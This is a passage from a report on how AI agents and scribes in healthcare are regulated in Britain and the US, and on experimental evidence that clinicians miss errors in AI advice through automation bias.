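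The Commission discussed agents in terms borrowed from medical training. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* cites minutes in which commissioners advised that deployment should mirror "human professional style progression", with agents having to succeed at simpler work before they take on riskier tasks. The final report recommends something similar for new AI models in general. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposal to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would work under close supervision and tight limits until it was shown to be safe in real use. It would then get fuller authorization, and monitoring would continue for as long as it stayed in use.

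Since the MHRA authorizes devices, an agent outside device law would not need an L-plate. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants an updated definition of a medical device, to make clearer which AI products the law covers. The Commission also found that many makers declare their own software to be class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. It suggested that some of these products may need more than self-registration before use.

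Other recommendations concern the hospital more than the product. Contracts between makers and health care providers should set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff do not carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The health departments would develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to use a given AI product. The Commission wrote these proposals for medical products, but a hospital could put the same contract terms into an agreement for an AI scribe or inbox drafter without waiting for the law to change.

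There was strong agreement in the Commission's call for evidence, which drew 761 responses according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, that AI should not be fully responsible for clinical decisions. Patient Safety Learning reports that patients expected a clinician to check such decisions, and that industry supported keeping a human in the loop. But health professionals warned that clinicians might rely on AI at the expense of their own judgment, which would make the check less useful than patients suppose. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, made the same point in its response to the report. It wrote that, without care, a person stays "nominally responsible" for a decision the system has in practice already made, and that this concern matters more with agents that act on people's behalf.

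The Commission recommends that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors (how people work with a product in practice) throughout design, development and testing. This could lead to actual tests of human review. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomes the recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. It has recently opened an investigation into the use of AI scribes in hospitals.

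### Note-writing scribes in the NHS

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, published on July 29, 2026, had already set out when scribes, which British officials call ambient voice technology, count as medical devices. According to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*, a scribe is not a device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe, summarize conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. It is a device if it supports diagnosis, treatment or prevention, or if it acts automatically, for example by placing orders without a clinician's review.

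Clinician review helps determine legal status in Britain. An AI scribe that orders a blood test by itself is a medical device. If a doctor dictates the order and the scribe writes it down for approval, the maker can argue that the product only transcribes. A scribe that suggested the test would be harder to exempt, even if a doctor approved the order, because it would be supporting diagnosis. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells hospitals to check closely what their chosen product can do and make sure it has device certification if required. A software update that adds suggestions to a product that only takes notes could mean that it needs certification.

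The guidance relaxed the requirements for the simplest products. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* points out that earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to have class I registration to join the NHS's list of self-certified scribes. The loss is limited because class I makers assess themselves, and registration never showed that anyone independent had measured a scribe's errors. But registration did place the maker under device law, including its duty to report serious incidents.

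National Health Executive reports that the MHRA holds clinicians fully responsible for reviewing and validating the transcripts, summaries, codes and letters that AI scribes produce. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that this relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The objection is strongest for omissions, because a doctor can correct a wrong dose without knowing anything about AI but will notice a missing symptom only by remembering that the patient mentioned it.

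### US state laws that require or reward review

American states license health professionals, so they can regulate how a professional uses AI even if the FDA has no authority over the software. Several states now require clinician review or offer a benefit in return for it.

California's Senate Bill 903 concerns mental health care. The legislature passed it in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), written by Azra Bihorac the day before that deadline, sets out the final text. The bill confines AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supplementary support. Without a licensed professional's review and approval, an AI system may not:

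- make therapeutic decisions;
- hold therapeutic conversations with patients;
- produce a diagnosis, an assessment, a recommendation or a plan for treatment;
- infer what a patient is feeling or what mental state the patient is in;
- screen patients or sort them by urgency.

The bill makes two exceptions. An AI system may talk with patients without clinician review if the FDA has authorized it for that use and it complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but a professional must still make any therapeutic decision. An AI system may also score a standardized questionnaire and send the result to a professional, but it may not use the score to judge the patient's condition or how urgently the patient needs care.

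TechNet, a technology industry group, objected in August, before the final amendments, that the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools when behavioral health workers are already scarce. The concern is valid, because a patient who waits weeks for someone to read a questionnaire may get worse. Bihorac replies with the case of a patient who talks to a counseling agent for more than 12 hours a day, which she says a clinician can recognize as harmful and the software cannot. The example is weak because software can easily count the hours and raise an alarm, and a clinician will only know about them if somebody provides the log. The better argument for the bill is that deciding what a score means for a patient often requires facts that are not in the questionnaire.

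Illinois passed a similar law in August 2025. It bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. A Texas law in force since September 2025 covers medicine more broadly. It allows practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis if they review all AI-created records to the state medical board's standards and tell patients that they use AI.

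California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to say so in each message and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. This gives clinics a reason to have providers review the drafts, but the law sets no standard for that review. A doctor could approve a wrong draft after a glance, and the patient would receive the error without the notice.

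These laws can apply to an agent that is not certified as a medical device. Their weakness is that they mostly treat review as either done or not done. An inspector can check whether a doctor signed a treatment plan much more easily than whether the doctor would have noticed a mistake in it. State laws also face federal opposition. According to Baker Donelson, a December 2025 executive order targeted those that the Trump administration regards as barriers to AI.

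### What doctors' organizations want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US physicians, published a framework for agents in October 2026. Its main principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). This principle is similar to the British L-plate. Because the framework is a professional standard, it need not depend on whether the software is a device. It is voluntary, so an agent's maker can ignore it unless hospitals or insurers require it.

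A later AMA brief deals with liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) states that physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. In the AMA's view, physicians should not have to be the last barrier between the AI and the patient when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it.

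In comments on the FDA's discussion paper, groups representing health care providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the companies making these devices are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

Both positions suit the people who hold them, because doctors and hospitals would otherwise pay more of the damages. The argument about control is still a good one, because a developer can run a model on thousands of test cases, while a doctor sees one draft at a time and usually can't tell how often similar drafts are wrong. But hospitals also have some control, since they decide how many drafts each doctor must check and which patient records the agent can read. A change in FDA policy on devices would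 not affect a scribe or inbox drafter that is not a device.

A hypothetical case shows how the three responsibilities might divide. An agent drafts a prescription at a dose too high for a patient with weak kidneys, and a doctor signs it. If the model failed to use a kidney result in the record, the developer is mainly at fault. The hospital is at fault if it never connected the agent to the laboratory system or gave the doctor only a few seconds to review each draft. If the screen showed a warning and the doctor had time to read it, the doctor bears much of the blame. Several of these failures could occur together, and a court would need the agent's logs to separate them.

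### Whether to license agents like clinicians

Some proposals would license AI agents much as clinicians are licensed. Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejected this idea in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2026. As Nonalgorithmic recounts, he argues that an agent remains "a technology product sold for profit", and that it can affect more people in one day than any licensed clinician. He wants independent reviewers to check the maker's promotional claims, and clinicians and developers to work out the conditions of use together, including which patients the agent serves, how it relates to human clinicians and how freely patients can reach it. An agent that adjusts blood-pressure drugs on a physician's recommendation may deserve a patient's trust, but the same software may be riskier if anyone can use it without a physician.

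The case for licensing starts from the Dresden researchers' point that device rules fit agents poorly, since one agent may handle a prescription, a referral and a message from a worried patient within the same hour. A professional license already covers varied work. It sets a scope of practice, follows supervised training, and allows a board to investigate complaints and suspend the holder. A license would also depend on what the agent does, so a company could not avoid it by describing a prescribing agent as office software. The Commission's idea of progression borrows the most attractive part of this model, but the Commission has not proposed licensing agents.

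The analogy fails in several places. Medical exams work partly because people who pass them usually have many abilities the exams don't test, which is a much less safe assumption about a language model. Unlike a doctor, an agent can also become a different system after qualifying, because the company can replace its model overnight. The threat of losing a career gives doctors a strong reason to be careful, but it can't deter an agent, and patients cannot sue an agent because it is not a legal person. A board would have to act against the company, as a product regulator does.

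Sharfstein's objection about scale is the most persuasive. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug could harm that doctor's patients, but an agent with the same flaw could repeat the error in thousands of clinics before a licensing board finished its first investigation. Companies would need to monitor all copies of the agent together to find such errors, and licensing boards have little experience supervising that kind of monitoring. Regulators can require supervised stages and a defined scope, and can have the power to suspend an agent, without treating it as a practitioner. Licensing would also cover agents that device law excludes, but states can cover them by regulating the use of AI in care, as Illinois and Texas have done.

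### Whether liability makes reviewers more careful

Lawmakers can also leave the matter to the courts, which can hold a clinician liable for negligent review. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) finds strong arguments for requiring a human in the loop in Britain, and says that person should then be liable for negligent supervision. Without that liability, a doctor could approve drafts unread at no personal risk. But the article warns against treating clinicians as "liability sinks" for all harm from medical AI, since they may be unable to tell why a system produced an answer, and future agents may act with more autonomy.

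In a laboratory study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Malpractice law creates much weaker accountability. The participants knew they would soon have to account for their work, whereas a lawsuit may come years after the error, if the patient ever discovers it, and an insurer or employer usually pays the damages.

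Accountability also helps only if the reviewer is able to do better. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an accurate AI system, reduces its physicians to checking the output, and then gives them more patients because checking takes less time. The physicians will probably end up accepting whatever the system suggests. If such a clinic allowed 15 seconds for each draft, a doctor who feared a lawsuit might read the riskiest drafts first, which would be an improvement, but still wouldn't have the two minutes needed to look up a missing kidney result. Giorgetti and colleagues recommend training and enough time for review, and caution that physicians can't always make good use of an AI system's explanations.

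Liability may also cause new errors. Doctors who fear blame for accepting bad advice may start rejecting good advice. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues already did so in nine out of ten cases where good advice would have corrected them. Other doctors may stop using the tool. If the doctor takes most of the blame, the developer and the hospital also have less reason to fix the draft or the workload. Giorgetti and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sponge", a term from earlier work by Elish and Hwang.

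Liability is therefore most likely to improve review when the clinician had the time, information and authority to catch the error; otherwise it mainly assigns blame. The Commission reached a similar view. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that the Commission recognized the risk of liability sinks and observed that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage. She was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations on product liability.

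Other lawmakers have started to move some of the liability away from clinicians. Under SB 903, an employer that requires staff to use an AI tool is responsible for how the tool is deployed. Nonalgorithmic reports that another California bill from the same session, AB 2575, takes the same approach to clinical AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will be able to seek compensation from the maker of a defective agent without proving negligence, whether or not the agent is a medical device.

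## Theory and early experiments on why reviewers miss machine errors

A clinician can have the time, information and authority to catch an agent's error and still miss it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions about when reviewers fail and what would help them. Most of the early experiments had students or trainee doctors work with alerts, computer readings of heart tracings and other systems much simpler than today's agents.

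### Attention moves to other work

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) uses attention to explain both automation bias and complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. It found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Shifting attention away from a reliable machine is often sensible and usually has no bad consequences, so people learn to do it more. On this account, reviewers should miss more errors when they are busy and when the system has a good record.

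*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered the red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

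Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the events were evidently easy to spot for anyone who was looking. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Despite their errors, they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid, so the aid caused new errors but reduced the total.

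The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gave less support to the prediction about workload. Students prescribed either three or eight medicines per case, and in some cases they had to stop and calculate a dose. Neither change had a significant effect on automation bias. When the alerts were faulty, students missed the dangerous drug in 79% of simple cases and 75% of complex ones. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more, so workload could still have a smaller effect.

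### The suggestion anchors judgment

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who reads an agent's draft before thinking about the case may look for reasons to accept it and never consider what else could be wrong with the patient. If anchoring is the problem, reviewers should do better when they reach their own view first, or when the agent offers several suggestions instead of one.

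Novotny, Bond and colleagues compared single and multiple computer diagnoses in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram*. Thirty doctors in specialist training at a Czech hospital, half of them in cardiology, each read the same 100 heart tracings three times, four weeks apart. In one round the tracings had no computer diagnosis, in another a single diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and in the last four diagnoses, one of which was always correct.

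The cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong single diagnoses and the other doctors 42.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. Both groups accepted nearly 90% of the correct ones. Some doctors would have made the same mistakes unaided, but wrong suggestions also made doctors less accurate than they were with no suggestion. The doctors' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, which is a problem for any clinic that asks reviewers to seek a second opinion only when they feel unsure.

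Doctors were more accurate with four suggestions than with none, which the researchers attribute to weaker anchoring. However, the correct answer was always among the four, which made the task a multiple-choice test, and every doctor did the four-suggestion round last. An agent could list several possible orders instead of drafting one, but the right order might not be among them.

Experience probably helps but does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a later experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less than their junior colleagues. The review calls it plausible that the fluent text of language models makes the bias worse, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

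### Checking takes effort

Checking a draft thoroughly can take as long as writing it. A reviewer who skips the check saves time on every case, and the patient bears most of the harm when the draft is wrong. If this explanation is right, reviewers will catch fewer errors when they are rushed or have to search for the evidence, and more when the evidence appears beside the draft.

Skitka's group tested whether people fail to look at contrary evidence or look at it and dismiss it. They gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were and had to decide which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Another 69 students showed no such preference in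 a scenario about a car. Skitka concluded that people in the flight tasks had probably failed to check the gauges before following wrong instructions.

The written scenarios removed the effort of checking, so they show how people decide when they have all the facts in front of them. Lyell and colleagues cite other experiments in which some participants looked at all the necessary information and still followed incorrect advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Showing a kidney result next to a drafted prescription should help, but a doctor may still look at the number without considering what it means for the dose.

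Instructions to check don't remove the effort of checking either. Lyell and colleagues told their students always to check the alerts against the drug reference, but the students still showed automation bias. Clinicians may also lack the knowledge to check. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes law professor W. Nicholson Price II's argument that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate medical AI. More time would not necessarily make up for missing expertise. Price recommends giving clinicians limited, clearly defined oversight roles, and eventually testing AI systems for use with little clinician oversight.

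### Responsibility feels shared

People often put in less effort when they share a task with others, which psychologists call social loafing. A reviewer may similarly treat the software as a colleague who has already checked the work. If so, a second human reviewer may help less than expected, because each person can rely on the other as well as on the machine.

In the first flight experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. This feeling had a correlation of 0.44 with missing events and 0.66 with following wrong instructions. However, the students reported this feeling afterwards, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may have been describing what they did.

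Skitka's group then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Adding a second student made no significant difference to either kind of error. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have been distracting, but a pharmacist who double-checks a doctor's orders usually has other work too.

The same experiment tested some simple remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did telling students in training that they must verify them. Students whose training explained automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This training did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid failed to announce them. In those cases the aid gives people nothing to check, so they can notice the event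 only if they are already watching the gauges.

### Rare errors are harder to spot

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, as weapons are in airport luggage. After reviewing a hundred good drafts from an AI agent, a doctor expects the next one to be good too and may stop looking sooner. The share of errors that doctors catch should therefore fall as the agent becomes more accurate.

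None of these early experiments varied how often the system was wrong to test whether reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Their systems also failed often. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent for 12% of events, while the single diagnoses in the Czech study and the alerts in the prescribing study were wrong in half of cases. If rarity matters, doctors who review a highly accurate agent could catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

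Patient records give a more realistic error rate. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter in a Swedish primary health care setting* (2019) examined 988 patients whose heart tracings software had labeled as showing one of these two rhythm disorders. The label was wrong for 89 patients (9%). Primary care doctors corrected 53 of these errors (60%). Twelve patients received blood thinners they should not have had. The study covered only false diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often doctors noticed a rhythm disorder that the software had missed.

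### The average effect of wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. They estimated that wrong advice from decision support raised the risk of an incorrect decision by a relative 26%. If clinicians would get 20% of cases wrong unaided, they would get about 25% wrong after receiving wrong advice.

The effect varies widely between tasks. In the prescribing experiment, faulty alerts made students 58% more likely to miss a dangerous drug. Skitka's students missed more than 13 times as many unannounced events with the aid as without it, mainly because they missed so few without it. The 26% average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, and the review predates language models. The average also covers only cases where the advice is wrong. Goddard and colleagues note that most research found that clinicians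 performed better overall with decision support.

### How the errors add up

Whether a reviewer makes an agent safer depends on the agent's error rate, the reviewer's catch rate, and how often the reviewer wrongly overturns a correct output. The final error rate is:

agent's error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − agent's error rate) × wrongful overturn rate

Suppose an agent is wrong in 5% of cases, and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs. The final error rate is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 2.95%. The table gives the final error rate for other invented values, with wrongful overturns still at 1%.

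| Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Uncaught errors per 10,000 cases | Correct outputs overturned per 10,000 cases | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 500 | 95 | 5.95% |
| 5% | 30% | 350 | 95 | 4.45% |
| 5% | 60% | 200 | 95 | 2.95% |
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 95 | 1.45% |
| 4% | 40% | 240 | 96 | 3.36% |
| 1% | 40% | 60 | 99 | 1.59% |

For the agent with a 5% error rate, the reviewer has to catch at least 19% of errors to make up for the correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The net benefit of review can be small, as Skitka's flight experiment shows. Students with the aid responded correctly to 47% of the 12 events on which it failed, but they got nearly 6% of the other 88 wrong. Their overall error rate was 11.3%, compared with the 12% the aid would have had if it could have pressed the buttons itself.

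Now suppose that a company cuts the agent's error rate from 5% to 1%, but the reviewer becomes less watchful and catches only 40% of errors instead of 60%. Uncaught errors would still fall from 200 to 60 per 10,000 cases. Even if the reviewer stopped catching anything, only 100 would get through. But if the agent's error rate fell only to 4%, the same drop in the catch rate would raise uncaught errors to 240.

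The reviewer of the 1% agent appears to do more harm than good, because the final error rate rises to 1.59%. This assumes that the reviewer still overturns 1% of correct outputs, although someone who trusts the agent more would probably overturn fewer. If the reviewer overturned only 0.2%, the final error rate would be 0.8%. The formula also counts all errors equally. Refusing a safe renewal may mean an extra phone call for the patient, while approving a dangerous one could put the patient in the hospital, so a reviewer can be worth having even if the total number of errors goes up.

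The catch rate can also fall when the reviewer is just as careful as before. For example, the original agent's 500 errors might consist of 300 obvious ones that the reviewer catches and 200 subtle ones that the reviewer misses. If an update removes 250 of the obvious errors and 50 of the subtle ones, the catch rate drops from 60% to 25%, even though 50 fewer errors reach patients. A hospital that compares catch rates before and after an update therefore also needs to know how many errors the agent made and how hard they were to spot.

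## Controlled experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of language models would catch a model's mistakes. In the summer of 2025 they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (patient cases written for experiments). All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each vignette came with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which the physicians could read or ignore, and they could also use their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

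The scoring rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned a point for each plausible diagnosis among their top three. They could earn up to two points for the findings they cited for and against a diagnosis, two for their final diagnosis, and two for the next steps they proposed. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which recommendations each physician had received.

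Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20. The gap was wider for final diagnoses, which physicians got right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

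These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a doctor who reads it, because they cover all six vignettes, including the three in which everybody received good advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors. If the whole loss came from the three altered vignettes, the unadjusted gap in final diagnoses on those three would be about 29 points, compared with 14 across all six.

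### Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a doctor, so lower scores alone don't show that doctors are especially susceptible to errors from AI. The trial can't resolve this objection because every participant was offered AI advice.

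To separate automation bias from the effect of misleading information in general, researchers would need another group of physicians who received the same wrong recommendations but believed that a human colleague had written them. The amount by which this group did better than the physicians who were told the advice came from AI would measure automation bias. A group with no advice would also help, since some physicians would have missed these diagnoses unaided.

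Two earlier experiments come close to this comparison, and their results differ. *Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021) gave physicians advice on chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers told participants that some came from an AI system. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whichever source they believed it came from. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. Seeing an AI system's suggested doses changed their prescriptions significantly, while seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. This is only weak evidence that doctors defer more to machines, because one of two similarly sized effects can be statistically significant when the other is not.

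The objection matters less to a hospital that only wants to know whether its doctors will catch an agent's errors. A patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off because a colleague's bad advice would have had the same result. But the objection does matter when the hospital chooses a remedy. Teaching doctors how models fail should help if they defer to AI because they think machines are objective. If any plausible suggestion can lead them to a wrong diagnosis, changing when they see the suggestion may be more useful.

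The trial does not show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every physician took it. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The results do show that a course of this length is not enough. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same researchers, tests a behavioral nudge as an added safeguard.

### Doctors who could check the sources

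The physicians in Qazi's study saw recommendations without the supporting evidence. Many clinical products now link each answer to a guideline or textbook, and US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules partly because a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what doctors do with such sources.

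The researchers built CORA, which searches a collection of dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, searches again if necessary, and then gives an answer that cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all of whom had finished their specialist training, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

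The physicians' accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Together, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 (64.6%). The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment adopted correct advice far less often and resisted wrong advice more often. The two experiments differ in task and in what the doctors saw, so it is unclear whether the citations explain the contrast.

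The same counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who always followed it would have scored above the group's average. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians were right 48 times (52%) on their own and 31 times (34%) after seeing its answer. In six other cases, a physician gave up a right answer that CORA had also chosen, which suggests that reconsidering a question causes some errors even without wrong advice.

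The physicians' behavior depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's judgment | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No citation supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have support, and in 2 of 25 cases when it did not.

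These percentages come from very few decisions, and a single decision moves the 35% figure by more than four percentage points. The margin of error runs from 17% to 53% for that figure and from 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. Because the two ranges don't overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the exact size of the gap is uncertain, and 35% is not a reliable resistance rate for a hospital to plan around.

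A more serious problem is that the physicians rather than the researchers determined which answers appeared to have support, and they did so after seeing the answers. A physician who had guessed at first, or was already leaning toward CORA's answer, may have been readier to find a passage convincing, so the favorable rating would partly be a result of earlier doubt. Some questions may also have had an especially tempting wrong option, which would make both the passage and the answer look better. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is observational. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that truly support them, merely match the topic or contradict them, and with no passages at all.

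Citations were still a useful guide to whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% when they did not. In the decisions where no citation seemed to help and only one of the two was right, it was CORA in 50 and the physician in 25. Physicians mostly kept their own answers in these cases, which avoided 23 errors but missed 33 corrections, so being suspicious of unsupported answers lost them more correct answers than it saved.

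Doctors can review the basis for a recommendation and become more convinced of a wrong answer, which is a problem for the legal test. For example, a system might recommend the wrong dose for a patient with a skin infection and kidney disease, and cite a guideline on the infection. The guideline names the right drug and disease, but the quoted passage gives no dose for patients with kidney disease, and a busy doctor may not notice. Such software could satisfy a rule about reviewable sources, and its errors would resemble the ones that the physicians in Chanda's study resisted least often.

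The physicians also had to rate every passage before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. Doctors in a clinic can skip the sources. On the other hand, the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, which doctors might normally use to judge how far to trust a passage. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show whether citations made physicians safer or less safe overall. A regulator could find out by asking makers to report how well doctors resist wrong advice with and without the sources displayed.

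### Errors in reading medical images

An earlier study in radiology found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

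Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, an error that can lead to unnecessary follow-up for a healthy woman.

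The experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions, so the 60-point gap for the inexperienced group combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the suggestions did not come from a real product. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, because even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

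Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two vignettes without AI as a baseline, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

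Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations showing which features the model had relied on. The biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over clinicians who saw no explanations could easily be due to chance.

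University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanatory images that highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who understood these images had good reason to reject the predictions, whereas Chanda's passages made wrong answers look better than they were. Clinicians still lost most of the same accuracy. Showing readers the basis of a recommendation does not ensure that they will draw the right conclusion from it.

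### Pathologists under a countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells. The experts first made their estimates without AI, then repeated them two weeks later with predictions from a working AI system. In each round, they had a limit of ten seconds per image for half of the images.

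The AI was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. On average, its help moved the experts' estimates closer to the truth. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells needed for one form of genetic sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong one. In 29 assessments the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one, so its influence at this threshold did slightly more harm than good.

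The 7% suggests a smaller effect than Dratsch's results, but its denominator is all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The 7% may also include errors that the AI did not cause, because an expert who estimates 24% one day could easily say 26% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

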